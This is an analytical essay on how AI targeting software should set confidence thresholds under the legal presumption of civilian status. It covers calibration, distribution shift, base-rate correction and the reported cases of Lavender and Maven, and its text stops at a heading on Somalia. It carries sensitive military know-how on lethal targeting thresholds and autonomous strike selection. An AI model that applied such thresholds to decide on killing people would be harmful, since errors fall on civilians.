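A classifier can abstain from labeling a case that is too uncertain. Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. In the version that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes, abstaining carries a penalty, *R*, and the model should abstain whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than *R*.

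For a model that sorts people into lawful targets and protected persons, the rule works as follows:

- Answer "lawful target" if (1 − p) × C is less than R, which means *p* is above 1 − R/C.
- Answer "protected" if p × M is less than R, which means *p* is below R/M.
- Abstain if *p* lies between those two values.

Suppose *C* is 100, *M* is 10 and *R* is 2. The model then outputs "lawful target" when the probability that the person is one is above 0.98, outputs "protected" when it is below 0.20, and abstains in between. If the model could not abstain, the threshold for "lawful target" would drop to 0.909. The option to abstain therefore means that a person at 0.95 gets a second look instead of being labelled a target.

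*R* represents the downside of taking that second look, such as the fuel the drone uses or the chance that the person will leave. If *R* rises above about 9, the model never abstains and the threshold returns to 0.909. This can happen unintentionally, because a model that abstains on thousands of people leaves its users little time for each one, which makes the second look less useful.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and refusals when a model misestimates its probabilities. It reports better results on remote-sensing images from a separate threshold for each class. An army could likewise set a higher threshold for the label "lawful target" than for the label "protected".

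Abstention only postpones the decision about a person. When the drone has to return to base, somebody must still decide whether to fire, and Chow's mathematics does not determine the answer.

### Three ways to build in the presumption

Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Developers could build that rule into software as a high threshold, as a starting probability, or as the default when a model abstains.

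**A high threshold** would treat everyone who scores below, for example, 0.99 as a civilian. It is simple and easy to test, but it ignores how much evidence supports the score. One man may score 0.99 because analysts watched him fire a mortar, and another because he lives in a valley that nearly all civilians have left. The software treats them alike, although nobody has learned anything about the second man himself. If developers set the threshold by weighing the harm of striking a civilian against the harm of sparing a real target, it also falls as the target becomes more valuable, and the article contains no exception for valuable targets.

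**A starting probability** would assume that a person is almost certainly a civilian and require evidence to change that. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a model's output to a new base rate, and it is simplest in odds:

new odds = model's odds × (odds of being a fighter in the new population ÷ odds in the training data)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of fighters and civilians gives a man a score of 0.95 for being a fighter, or odds of 19 to 1. In the district described above, the odds that any given man is a fighter are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 49, a probability of 0.28. This correction assumes that fighters and civilians each look the same as they did in training.

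This removes a serious error, but the correction depends on the population, while the presumption applies everywhere. In a trench system where 98 per cent of the people are soldiers, the same correction raises the probability that the man is a soldier to 0.999. Developers could imitate the law by entering an artificially low starting figure, but the model would then no longer be calibrated. A long series of weak observations can also overcome any starting figure, as in the Kabul errands calculation.

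**A default** would let the software or its users conclude that a person's status is undetermined, and then treat that person as a civilian. This fits the treaty best, because Article 50(1) requires civilian treatment in case of doubt and doesn't mention how common civilians are or how valuable the target is. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the drafters rejected an Australian proposal to presume a person a civilian "until his status is otherwise established", which would have been closer to a starting probability.

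In *Proportionality and Doubt*, published in Just Security, the legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque gives a practical reason for the default. Attackers would have less reason to try to verify a target if they were free to attack even after failing to verify it. He makes the point about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, but it applies equally to a person's status.

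The default is weak because it leaves "doubt" undefined. A developer who made the model abstain only at probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51 would satisfy the rule in name but protect almost nobody. The default therefore needs a demanding threshold, applied to probabilities corrected for the base rate. Even with both, the system still needs the instruction to hold fire when a person's status remains uncertain.

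### Can doubt be a number?

Some lawyers have proposed something close to the cost formula. Schmitt and his co-author Schauss, an American military lawyer, argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

The left side is the value of the attack's desired effect times the probability of achieving it. The right side is the weight of the unintended harm times its probability. The first probability is the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the weapon kills it, and the death has the intended military result. The second is the chance that the attacker has misidentified the target and the weapon kills it.

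A weapon is usually as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so that factor cancels out. If *N* stands for how far the death would bring about the intended result, the condition becomes

p > V_UH / (V_UH + N × V_DE)

This is Elkan's threshold, where *C* is the harm to a civilian and *M* is the expected military value. Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should apply their formulas mechanically, because the value of an attack can't be expressed mathematically, and they decline to name any threshold.

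In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects that if the required certainty simply varies with military and humanitarian stakes, soldiers may sometimes intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. The formula does permit this. Suppose reliable intelligence shows that one of 20 men leaving a building is an enemy commander, and that killing him is worth 20 times the harm of killing a civilian. The threshold is 1/21, or 0.048, and each man has a 0.05 probability of being the commander, so a soldier who followed the formula could shoot any of them. Schmitt and Schauss rule out attacks based on speculation, but this attack would be based on reliable intelligence.

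Haque wants a minimum level of certainty that no military advantage can lower. A soldier must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* describes this standard as "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the stakes. Schmitt and Schauss illustrate his scale with three armed men. A soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that the men are insurgents if they pose no immediate threat, but only "reasonably confident" if they seem about to attack a similar number of people. If they seem about to attack many more, it is enough that the soldier "reasonably believes" they are insurgents. Haque requires conclusive reason, in all but rare cases, for the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat.

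Haque's demand for reliable evidence adds something that a probability leaves out. In September 2015, coalition air strikes destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul and killed four people. Before the strikes, a drone had recorded 95 minutes of footage over three days. It showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition's report treated as consistent with a building that Islamic State used. Haque replies that the footage was equally consistent with a family home, so it verified nothing. Evidence that fits both explanations equally well, like this footage and the Kabul errands, does not change the odds.

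Philosophers disagree about whether any fixed threshold is defensible. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, finds "insurmountable obstacles" to borrowing the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and thinks decision theory is more promising, even for people who believe in strict moral prohibitions. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27 per cent risk of breaking a moral rule should be acceptable and a 28 per cent risk forbidden. He uses a weak principle of rational choice to argue that, in the simplest cases, a person must not do something with a 50 per cent or greater chance of breaking an absolute prohibition when a safe alternative exists. He concedes that this limit is too lenient for the gravest acts, because a judge should not punish someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent.

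Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, agrees with Haque that there must be a minimum, but would define it by the preponderance of the evidence, regardless of what the soldier believes. Ferzan, Haque and Tarsney reason differently, but all three would forbid shooting one of the 20 men. Their agreement is a good reason not to let any threshold based on weighing the harms of errors fall below 0.5, however valuable the target is.

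Another objection is that commanders have no such numbers. Voss points out that a commander's certainty about a target almost always comes second-hand, from intelligence analysis. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces "quantification logics" in targeting from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. Comparing the values is harder still. When diplomats negotiated the rule of proportionality in the 1970s, some objected that it weighed civilian losses against military advantage, which have no common measure.

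One alternative is to grade certainty in words. Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn that borrows its levels from American law on searches. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack enemy troops and equipment, "probable cause" for objects in normal civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in hostilities. American policy in 2013 required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Such phrases avoid false precision, but two analysts may understand "near certainty" differently, and a program cannot use the phrase as a threshold.

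The objection is right about the law, because no score captures everything a commander has to judge. But developers still have to choose a threshold, and a threshold of 0.8 implies that treating a protected person as a target is four times as bad as missing a legitimate target, even if nobody can say what a life is worth. Working out the ratio from a threshold also makes the comparison easier, because a commander who could never name the right ratio may still be sure that four is too low.

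The ratio does not have to be exact either. Ratios from 50 to 200 give thresholds from 0.980 to 0.995, and the figure by the ditch, at 0.36, is far below all of them. The choice of ratio does matter for someone at 0.99, who would pass some of these thresholds but not others. Haque, writing about proportionality, sees no good reason to hold fire over grave doubts about the facts but attack despite equally grave doubts about values. By that reasoning, if staff cannot agree on a ratio, the higher one should apply.

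### Soldiers' risk and disguised enemies

A soldier who wrongly spares a fighter may die as a result. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls a false belief that someone is a civilian the most significant threat to the combatant who holds it. Under Britain's declaration on the rule of doubt, the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops, and the ICRC's 2009 guidance includes likely harm to the attacking force among the relevant factors. If a spared fighter will immediately kill one soldier, and all lives count equally, then *C* equals *M* and the threshold is 0.5.

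Haque thinks that is too low, because killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. He says soldiers must take whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, or hold their fire. They must also take further precautions, unless these would increase the danger to themselves substantially more than they reduced it for civilians.

Ferzan replies that counting the difference between killing and letting die above the minimum counts it twice, and that the difference matters little anyway when soldiers owe special duties to one another. Her second point is persuasive for a sentry whose comrades are seconds from an attack, but much weaker for a strike that a headquarters has planned for weeks, because the planners can usually wait for better evidence.

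Neither side's argument justifies giving an unmanned weapon as much latitude as a soldier under fire. If only a drone is at risk, *M* is much smaller, and a cost ratio of 100 puts the threshold at 0.990. The operators may still have troops on the ground to protect, as in Uruzgan, but they cannot cite their own safety as a reason to fire. If an army let a drone fire with as much doubt as it allows its infantry, it would put civilians at greater risk without making any soldier safer.

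A confidence threshold can only rule attacks out, so even near certainty that someone is a lawful target does not oblige anyone to shoot. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which a young Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, although a machine programmed to kill lawful targets might have.

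Fighters who pose as civilians complicate the calculation. They may hide their weapons or travel with a child, and Schmitt and Schauss observe that weaker armed groups have learned how much this hampers an opponent who follows the law. An army might respond by lowering its threshold, arguing that a disguised fighter is especially dangerous to spare, which makes *M* larger. But disguise also weakens the evidence, which lowers *p* for every fighter who uses it.

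Lowering the threshold does not restore that evidence. In the district of 10,000 people, the lower threshold caught 60 more fighters but also flagged 480 more civilians, who had no part in the deception. Better intelligence could distinguish some disguised fighters from their neighbours. Without it, a lower threshold mainly shifts the burden of the enemy's tactics onto civilians.

### One setting, thousands of decisions

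A threshold in software affects everyone the software examines, whereas a soldier's judgement about a man with a spade affects that man and perhaps a few people nearby. Tarsney calculates that if people take 1,000 separate actions, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 0.99996. The expected number of deaths is ten. A threshold of 0.990 permits a risk of almost exactly 1 per cent per action.

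If its estimates of harm are right and stay the same, the cost formula already accounts for those deaths, because a thousand attacks that each prevent more harm than they risk also do so in total. But the tenth wrongful death in a village may do more damage than the first, because survivors may stop cooperating or join the enemy. A single model's mistakes are also not independent, and the deaths may fall heavily on one group, such as people who use crutches.

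People who believe that killing the innocent is absolutely prohibited face a harder problem, because they must explain how a thousand permissible risks can add up to near-certain killing. Tarsney's least bad answer is to judge each choice separately. He admits the awkward consequence that someone with a thousand buttons, each carrying a 1 per cent risk, may press them all, while someone who has only a master button that does the same thing may not press it.

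An officer who sets the threshold of an autonomous weapon can only make one choice for all cases at once. People using a decision-support system can still make a separate choice in each case if they examine each recommendation on its merits, but those separate choices largely disappear if they approve recommendations in bulk.

Speed can also increase the total number of civilians killed by mistake. The campaign organisation Article 36 says that so far there have been more attacks, with "scant human evaluation". Suppose an army makes 200 attacks a month and 10 per cent of them each kill one civilian by mistake, so 20 civilians die. Software then cuts the error rate to 3 per cent but lets the army make 2,000 attacks a month, and 60 civilians die. The threshold formula limits the risk in each attack but not the number of attacks. To keep the deaths at 20 a month, the army would have to cut its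 error rate to 1 per cent or make only about 667 attacks.

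## What happens when the people in view differ from the training data?

Every threshold calculated so far depends on a score meaning the same thing in use as in testing. But an army may train a model on images from one valley in summer and then use it over another in winter, where people wear different clothes and carry different things. When the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, engineers call the difference a distribution shift.

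Performance can drop sharply. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reviews a book by journalist Katrina Manson on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding people and objects in drone and satellite images. Models that had a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

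### Four kinds of change

The Philippine failure came from a change in appearance. Terrain, weather, clothing and the camera can all cause such a change. On a summer evening, when the ground is nearly as warm as skin, a person may be almost invisible in a thermal image. In winter, a long coat changes the outline of the body.

The proportion of fighters in a population can change even if everyone looks the same as before. Suppose 200 fighters live among 9,800 civilians, and 9,000 of the civilians flee. Fighters rise from 2 per cent of the population to 20 per cent, so a man with something long on his shoulder is much more likely to be one than before. If refugees then arrive from the next district, he becomes less likely to be a fighter.

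The training data may leave out some groups of people. Humanitarian deminers, for example, wear helmets, visors and body armour, and sweep the ground with long metal detectors. A model not trained on deminers will probably classify them as infantry. Maven's early models made comparable mistakes with objects. They labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Ukraine they struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

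Finally, the meaning of a feature can change. Suppose that 250 people in the district carry rifles and 200 of them are fighters, so a model correctly learns that a person with a rifle has an 80 per cent chance of being a fighter. The government then hands out rifles to 1,800 farmers. Only about 10 per cent of the people with rifles are now fighters, but the model still outputs 0.80. A better camera would not help, because the software already recognises the rifles. Correcting for the base rate would not help either, because there are still 200 fighters among the district's 10,000 people.

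Fighters can cause the same problem by imitating civilians. At first the model misses them, but if their enemy retrains it on examples of fighters dressed as farmers, it will start to flag farmers. Something similar may be happening with vehicles in Ukraine, where teams that launch long-range drones travel in a type of civilian-style truck. Euromaidan Press (2026) criticised the Ukrainians for revealing a launcher in May, because Russia needs a certain number of images to train its AI drones to hit the trucks. If the training works, anyone who drives a similar truck is at risk.

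### Correcting for a different base rate

A changed base rate is the easiest of these problems to correct. Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and it gives a man a score of 0.90. If the model was calibrated, nine out of ten training examples with that score were fighters, so his appearance was nine times as common among fighters as among civilians. Suppose 9 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians look like him. In a district with 200 fighters and 9,800 civilians, that is 18 fighters and 98 civilians, so the probability that he is a fighter is 18/116, or about 0.155.

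The general formula is the odds formula given earlier, rewritten for probabilities. If *p* is the model's score, *b* the share of fighters in the training data and *b′* their share in the new place, then

p′ = p(b′/b) / [p(b′/b) + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

With *p* at 0.90, *b* at 0.5 and *b′* at 0.02, the corrected probability is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.196), or 0.155. The model would have to output 0.998 for the corrected probability to reach 0.909, the threshold for a cost ratio of 10.

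The difficulty is finding *b′*, since nobody takes a census of fighters. Engineers can estimate it from the share of people the software flags, *f*, if they know the share of fighters it flags, *t*, and the share of civilians it flags, *u*:

b′ = (f − u) / (t − u)

The looser setting described earlier flagged 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians, or 670 of the 10,000 people. From that count, the formula correctly estimates that 2 per cent of the population are fighters. But if unfamiliar clothing makes the software flag 7 per cent of civilians, it will flag 866 people, and engineers who still assume 5 per cent will estimate that 4.3 per cent of the population are fighters. The man's corrected probability then rises from 0.155 to about 0.29 because of false alarms about other civilians.

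Some American planners would simply assume the base rate. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an argument Manson heard about a war in the western Pacific. The argument is that once commercial ships and small civilian boats have had time to leave a section of sea, everything still there is essentially enemy, so algorithms that can't identify a particular ship are good enough. If 98 per cent of the vessels really were hostile, a score of 0.90 would become 0.998. A fishing boat with a broken engine would get the same score, even though its crew were civilians.

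### Confident and wrong

The presumption of civilian status applies when there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian. A model used in conditions unlike those it was trained on can give a wrong label a very high score. A crew that relies on that score will feel no doubt and so will not apply the presumption.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, describes a US Air Force test of an experimental program on data that differed from its training data. The program was trained on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident, and he blamed the training data. The test involved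 missiles, not people, but drones also view people from constantly changing angles.

The logistic function helps explain how this happens. Take the rule from the EPFL teaching example, z = 0.9x − 0.4, and suppose that *x* was between 0 and 3 for every training example. The highest possible score in training was then 0.909. A new case with an *x* of 10 has a *z* of 8.6 and a score of 0.9998, although nothing in the training data resembled it. The score depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between the classes, and an unfamiliar case can lie very far from it. Image models use much longer formulas, but many end with the same kind of step.

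In law, the attacker's doubt is what matters. An officer who knows that a model was trained on images of Afghan deserts and is now being used in Ukrainian snow has reason to doubt its labels, whatever confidence score it displays. Under the Galić judgment, the test is what a person could reasonably believe on the information available, which would include a warning that the model was outside its tested conditions. But somebody has to notice the change and tell the crew. Otherwise, the duty to verify is the only safeguard left before an attack, as it was with the outdated record behind the Minab strike.

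Newer models seem less prone to this failure. Researchers measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's outputs into bands by confidence, take the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. If the Air Force program was 90 per cent confident every time, its error was 0.65. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older image models with current ones on images that differed more and more from the training data. The older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the current ones moved only slightly towards overconfidence. On synthetically corrupted images, the current models' calibration error was lower than on familiar ones. That can happen if a model is underconfident on familiar images, because corruption then lowers its accuracy towards its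 stated confidence.

So confident error is not inevitable, but the result may not apply to weapons. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, partly because drones carry cheap chips with little computing power. The best-calibrated models may well be too large to run on those chips.

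A model with a low overall calibration error can still be poorly calibrated for one group. Suppose a model gives 200 people a confidence of 0.80. It is right for 95 of the 100 in local dress and 65 of the 100 in unfamiliar dress. Overall it is right 80 per cent of the time, so its measured calibration error is zero, yet it is overconfident by 15 percentage points for the second group.

### What is known from the field

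The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats them. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are out of date because computer vision has improved a great deal since, but no comparable figures for the current system appear to be public. They also measured how well objects such as tanks were recognised, not whether anyone was correctly identified as a civilian.

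Figures of this kind can mislead even when they are correct. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate for people, vehicles and buildings a week into combat trials in the Middle East. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in its early use in Somalia were wrong. The locations differed, but both figures could be true of a single place. If a district contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles and 56 per cent of its detections are wrong. The second figure matters more to people near the objects it wrongly marks. According to *Point, click, destroy*, long after Maven arrived in Ukraine it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre,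 which would be 10,000 over 1,000 square kilometres.

Maven has also detected people that analysts were slow to see. Just before one American drone strike, a shepherd walked into view, and an analyst took 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is good evidence for using such software to stop attacks, because the software only had to find a person, and the analyst could then work out that he was a shepherd.

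Manson says that in February 2022 Maven's software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Its engineers collected more satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Some difficulties are harder to remove. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, says that snow, dense foliage and decoys are among the things that hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape.

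Ukrainian developers report similar limits. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure doesn't measure how often the software marks civilians as targets. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk does so "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". He favours more autonomy, but thinks automatic targeting works best in massive offensives against uncamouflaged targets.

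Little is public about how well the newest systems perform. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the American drones she had investigated, although some algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Russia has used automatic target recognition in combat. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes a drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. An operator is believed to send such a drone towards a place such as a petrol station, where the drone itself selects the final target, such as propane tanks. A model trained to find propane tanks doesn't need a class for the people beside them, so a drone using it could identify its targets with perfect accuracy and still kill civilians in every strike.

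### Recalibration

The simplest remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a model's scores without retraining the model. Engineers divide the model's raw output, *z*, by a number, *T*, before converting it to a score. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a *z* of about 2.2, so if *T* is 2, *z* becomes 1.1 and the score drops to 0.75. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the scores agree best with a set of labelled examples.

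A value of *T* chosen in one valley may be wrong in the next, so the army needs labelled examples from the new place. Temperature scaling also can't repair a serious failure, because in a model with two classes, dividing *z* by a positive number can move a score towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. If only a quarter of the people with a score of 0.90 are fighters, no value of *T* will bring the score down to 0.25.

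Engineers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tests one such method on two collections of small everyday images with increasing amounts of corruption. At every level, the method had lower calibration error than most competing methods. It also remained well calibrated when the researchers trained a language model on one set of questions and tested it on others. These results are progress on changes in appearance, but corrupting an image doesn't change its correct label. The image test therefore doesn't cover features whose meaning changes, such as the farmers' rifles.

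### Detecting unfamiliar people

Another approach is to add a check that measures how much an image differs from the training data and withholds the label if the difference is too large. A drone crew would then see a warning that the system is uncertain instead of a label. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that report their uncertainty, explains how researchers score these checks. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

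The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. One of the thesis's unfamiliar sets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. A house number differs from most other things much more than a deminer differs from a soldier. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a district belong to groups missing from the training data. A check that catches 90 per cent of them and raises false alarms about 5 per cent of everyone else will raise 585 alarms, 495 of them false. It will miss ten people, who will keep whatever score the classifier gave them.

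Some changes leave nothing unusual in the image for a check to find:

| Kind of change | Does the image look unfamiliar? | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Different appearance | Usually | A check for unusual images, or a trial on local footage |
| Different base rate | No | Population estimates, or a jump in the share of people flagged |
| New kinds of people | Sometimes | Contact with the organisations working in the area |
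| Changed meaning | No | Reports from people who know who carries rifles, and why |

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes closest to a statistical version of legal doubt, because it lets the software output more than one label. Engineers take labelled examples that the model did not train on and record the probability it gave to each correct label. If they have 999 examples and will accept an error rate of 1 per cent, they use the tenth-lowest of those probabilities as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.03, the software outputs every label whose probability is at least 0.03.

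A man with probabilities of 0.90 for "fighter" and 0.10 for "civilian" gets both labels, so his status is in doubt and the crew must treat him as a civilian. A man with 0.98 and 0.02 gets only "fighter". The mathematics guarantees that the assigned labels will include the correct one at least 99 per cent of the time on average, even if the model is poor.

The guarantee holds only if the new people resemble the examples as closely as if both were random samples from the same population. Suppose unfamiliar clothing in a new district lowers the software's estimated probability of "civilian" below 0.03 for a fifth of civilians. The software will label that fifth as fighters only, so the error rate for civilians will be 20 per cent, without any warning. Engineers can give more weight to examples that resemble the new images, but this doesn't help if the same appearance now indicates a different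 status.

Even without any shift, the 1 per cent error limit is an average over everyone. In a district of 10,000 people, 200 of them fighters, it allows about 100 errors, and all of them could be civilians labelled only as fighters. Calculating the cutoff for "civilian" from confirmed civilians alone would be safer, because on average no more than 1 per cent of civilians would then lose that label.

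### Testing on the spot

An army can also test the software where it intends to use it, before anyone acts on its labels. Engineers can start without labelled examples by running several models on local images and counting how often they agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares ways of predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar data, found that agreement ranked performance almost correctly on two datasets, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926, even though calibration had deteriorated greatly on both. Agreement can therefore be useful when models' confidence scores are unreliable. But a rank correlation measures only how accurate the order is, so the top-ranked model may still be unfit for use. Models trained on the same mislabelled strikes may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

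To measure the error rate, the army needs to test the model on people whose status it has confirmed. A model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 300 of them (0.99 to the power of 300), so an army that wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent needs to test about 300 civilians without an error. The stricter setting in the earlier example was supposed to flag only 0.1 per cent of civilians, and confirming that would take about 3,000 civilians, again without an error. They have to be different people, because 3,000 frames of one farmer provide little more information than a single frame.

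Few armies at war will have time for such testing. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that AI drones need long-term testing in different battlefield environments, while CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies choose small models because they can retrain them quickly as conditions change. Both are sensible responses to a changing battlefield, but they conflict because retraining produces a new model, and the results from the 3,000 civilians were measured on the old one.

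## What happened where AI helped to select targets?

Armed forces rarely publish test results for the software that helps them find targets, so outsiders have to judge it from leaks, press reports and investigations of particular strikes. The fullest public accounts concern Lavender, a program that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza to score individual people, and Project Maven, which American forces have used in Syria, Somalia and Iran. Maven detected a vehicle in Syria, and in Iran it recommended a building that military records wrongly described as part of a naval base.

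### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They told him that the Lavender program gave most of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members, and it scored everyone else by how closely their data matched. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a program could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often.

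Someone still had to choose the threshold for listing a person as a potential target. One officer said that the list peaked at 37,000 people, but that the number kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, the program also flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained to label those employees as militants will flag people who resemble them, and improving the model will make it do so more reliably.

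The best-known figure about Lavender is its error rate of about 10 per cent. According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that the program identified affiliation with Hamas correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the army then approved its general use. If the error rate held for a list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. A sample of 400 names would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the number could have been between roughly 2,600 and 4,800.

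The choice of criterion is a bigger problem than the margin of error. Hamas both governed Gaza and fought Israel, so a clerk or a policeman could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. Affiliation alone does not meet the ICRC's test of a continuous combat function. If the checkers accepted affiliation as proof, they counted such civilians as correct identifications, and the share of protected people on the list was probably higher than 10 per cent. The rate would also have become outdated whenever the army moved the threshold.

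Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. This check could catch a woman whom the program had flagged by mistake, but it could not distinguish a fighter from his brother or from a stranger who had acquired his old phone. The officers also said that the army often bombed low-ranking men at home, using other software that signalled when they had arrived. They said it accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in each such strike, so misidentifying one man could lead to the death of his whole family.

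The Israeli military rejects this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently to make sure that an attack would be lawful. Part of this is compatible with what the officers said, since an army can require a proper examination that its staff do not carry out.

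Later reporting has weakened the first part of the denial by showing that Unit 8200 had a system of the kind the military denied using. Within days of the denial, The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture by the unit's head of artificial intelligence. He described a machine-learning tool for finding "dangerous people", which starts from known members of a group, calculates their circles of contacts, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said that the unit had used it in Gaza in 2021, and stressed that people make the decisions. He did not call the tool Lavender, and the lecture is not evidence of how officers used such scores after October 2023.

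In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces still obeyed the law. The report supports what Abraham's sources said about civilian deaths. It also means that much of the harm came from a limit that commanders set, and would have occurred even if the target list had contained no errors.

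The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 per cent. The military disputed the figures. Lavender's error rate cannot be calculated from them, because the death total includes bystanders, fighters not named in the database, and people killed in strikes unrelated to the program. To measure Lavender's errors, investigators would need its list of targets and a reliable account of what each person on it did.

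### The vehicle at Barisha

Project Maven has two parts. Its detection algorithms find people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, combines those detections with satellite, radar and text data on a single screen where staff can plan strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case in which the detection algorithms contributed to a deadly attack.

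In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. They had aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. The AI system Maven detected their vehicle, which the military's observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

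Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Shabibi does not report that the software labelled it hostile, so people seem to have drawn that conclusion. Maven's quick detection of the shepherd, described earlier, would have given a crew a reason to hold fire, but at Barisha a detection gave a commander something to attack. A system that detects more people and vehicles can make an attack safer or more dangerous for civilians, depending on what its users assume about what it detects.

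The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the programme, so for more than six years nobody outside the military could ask what the software had shown or who had interpreted its output.

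### More strikes and more deaths in Somalia

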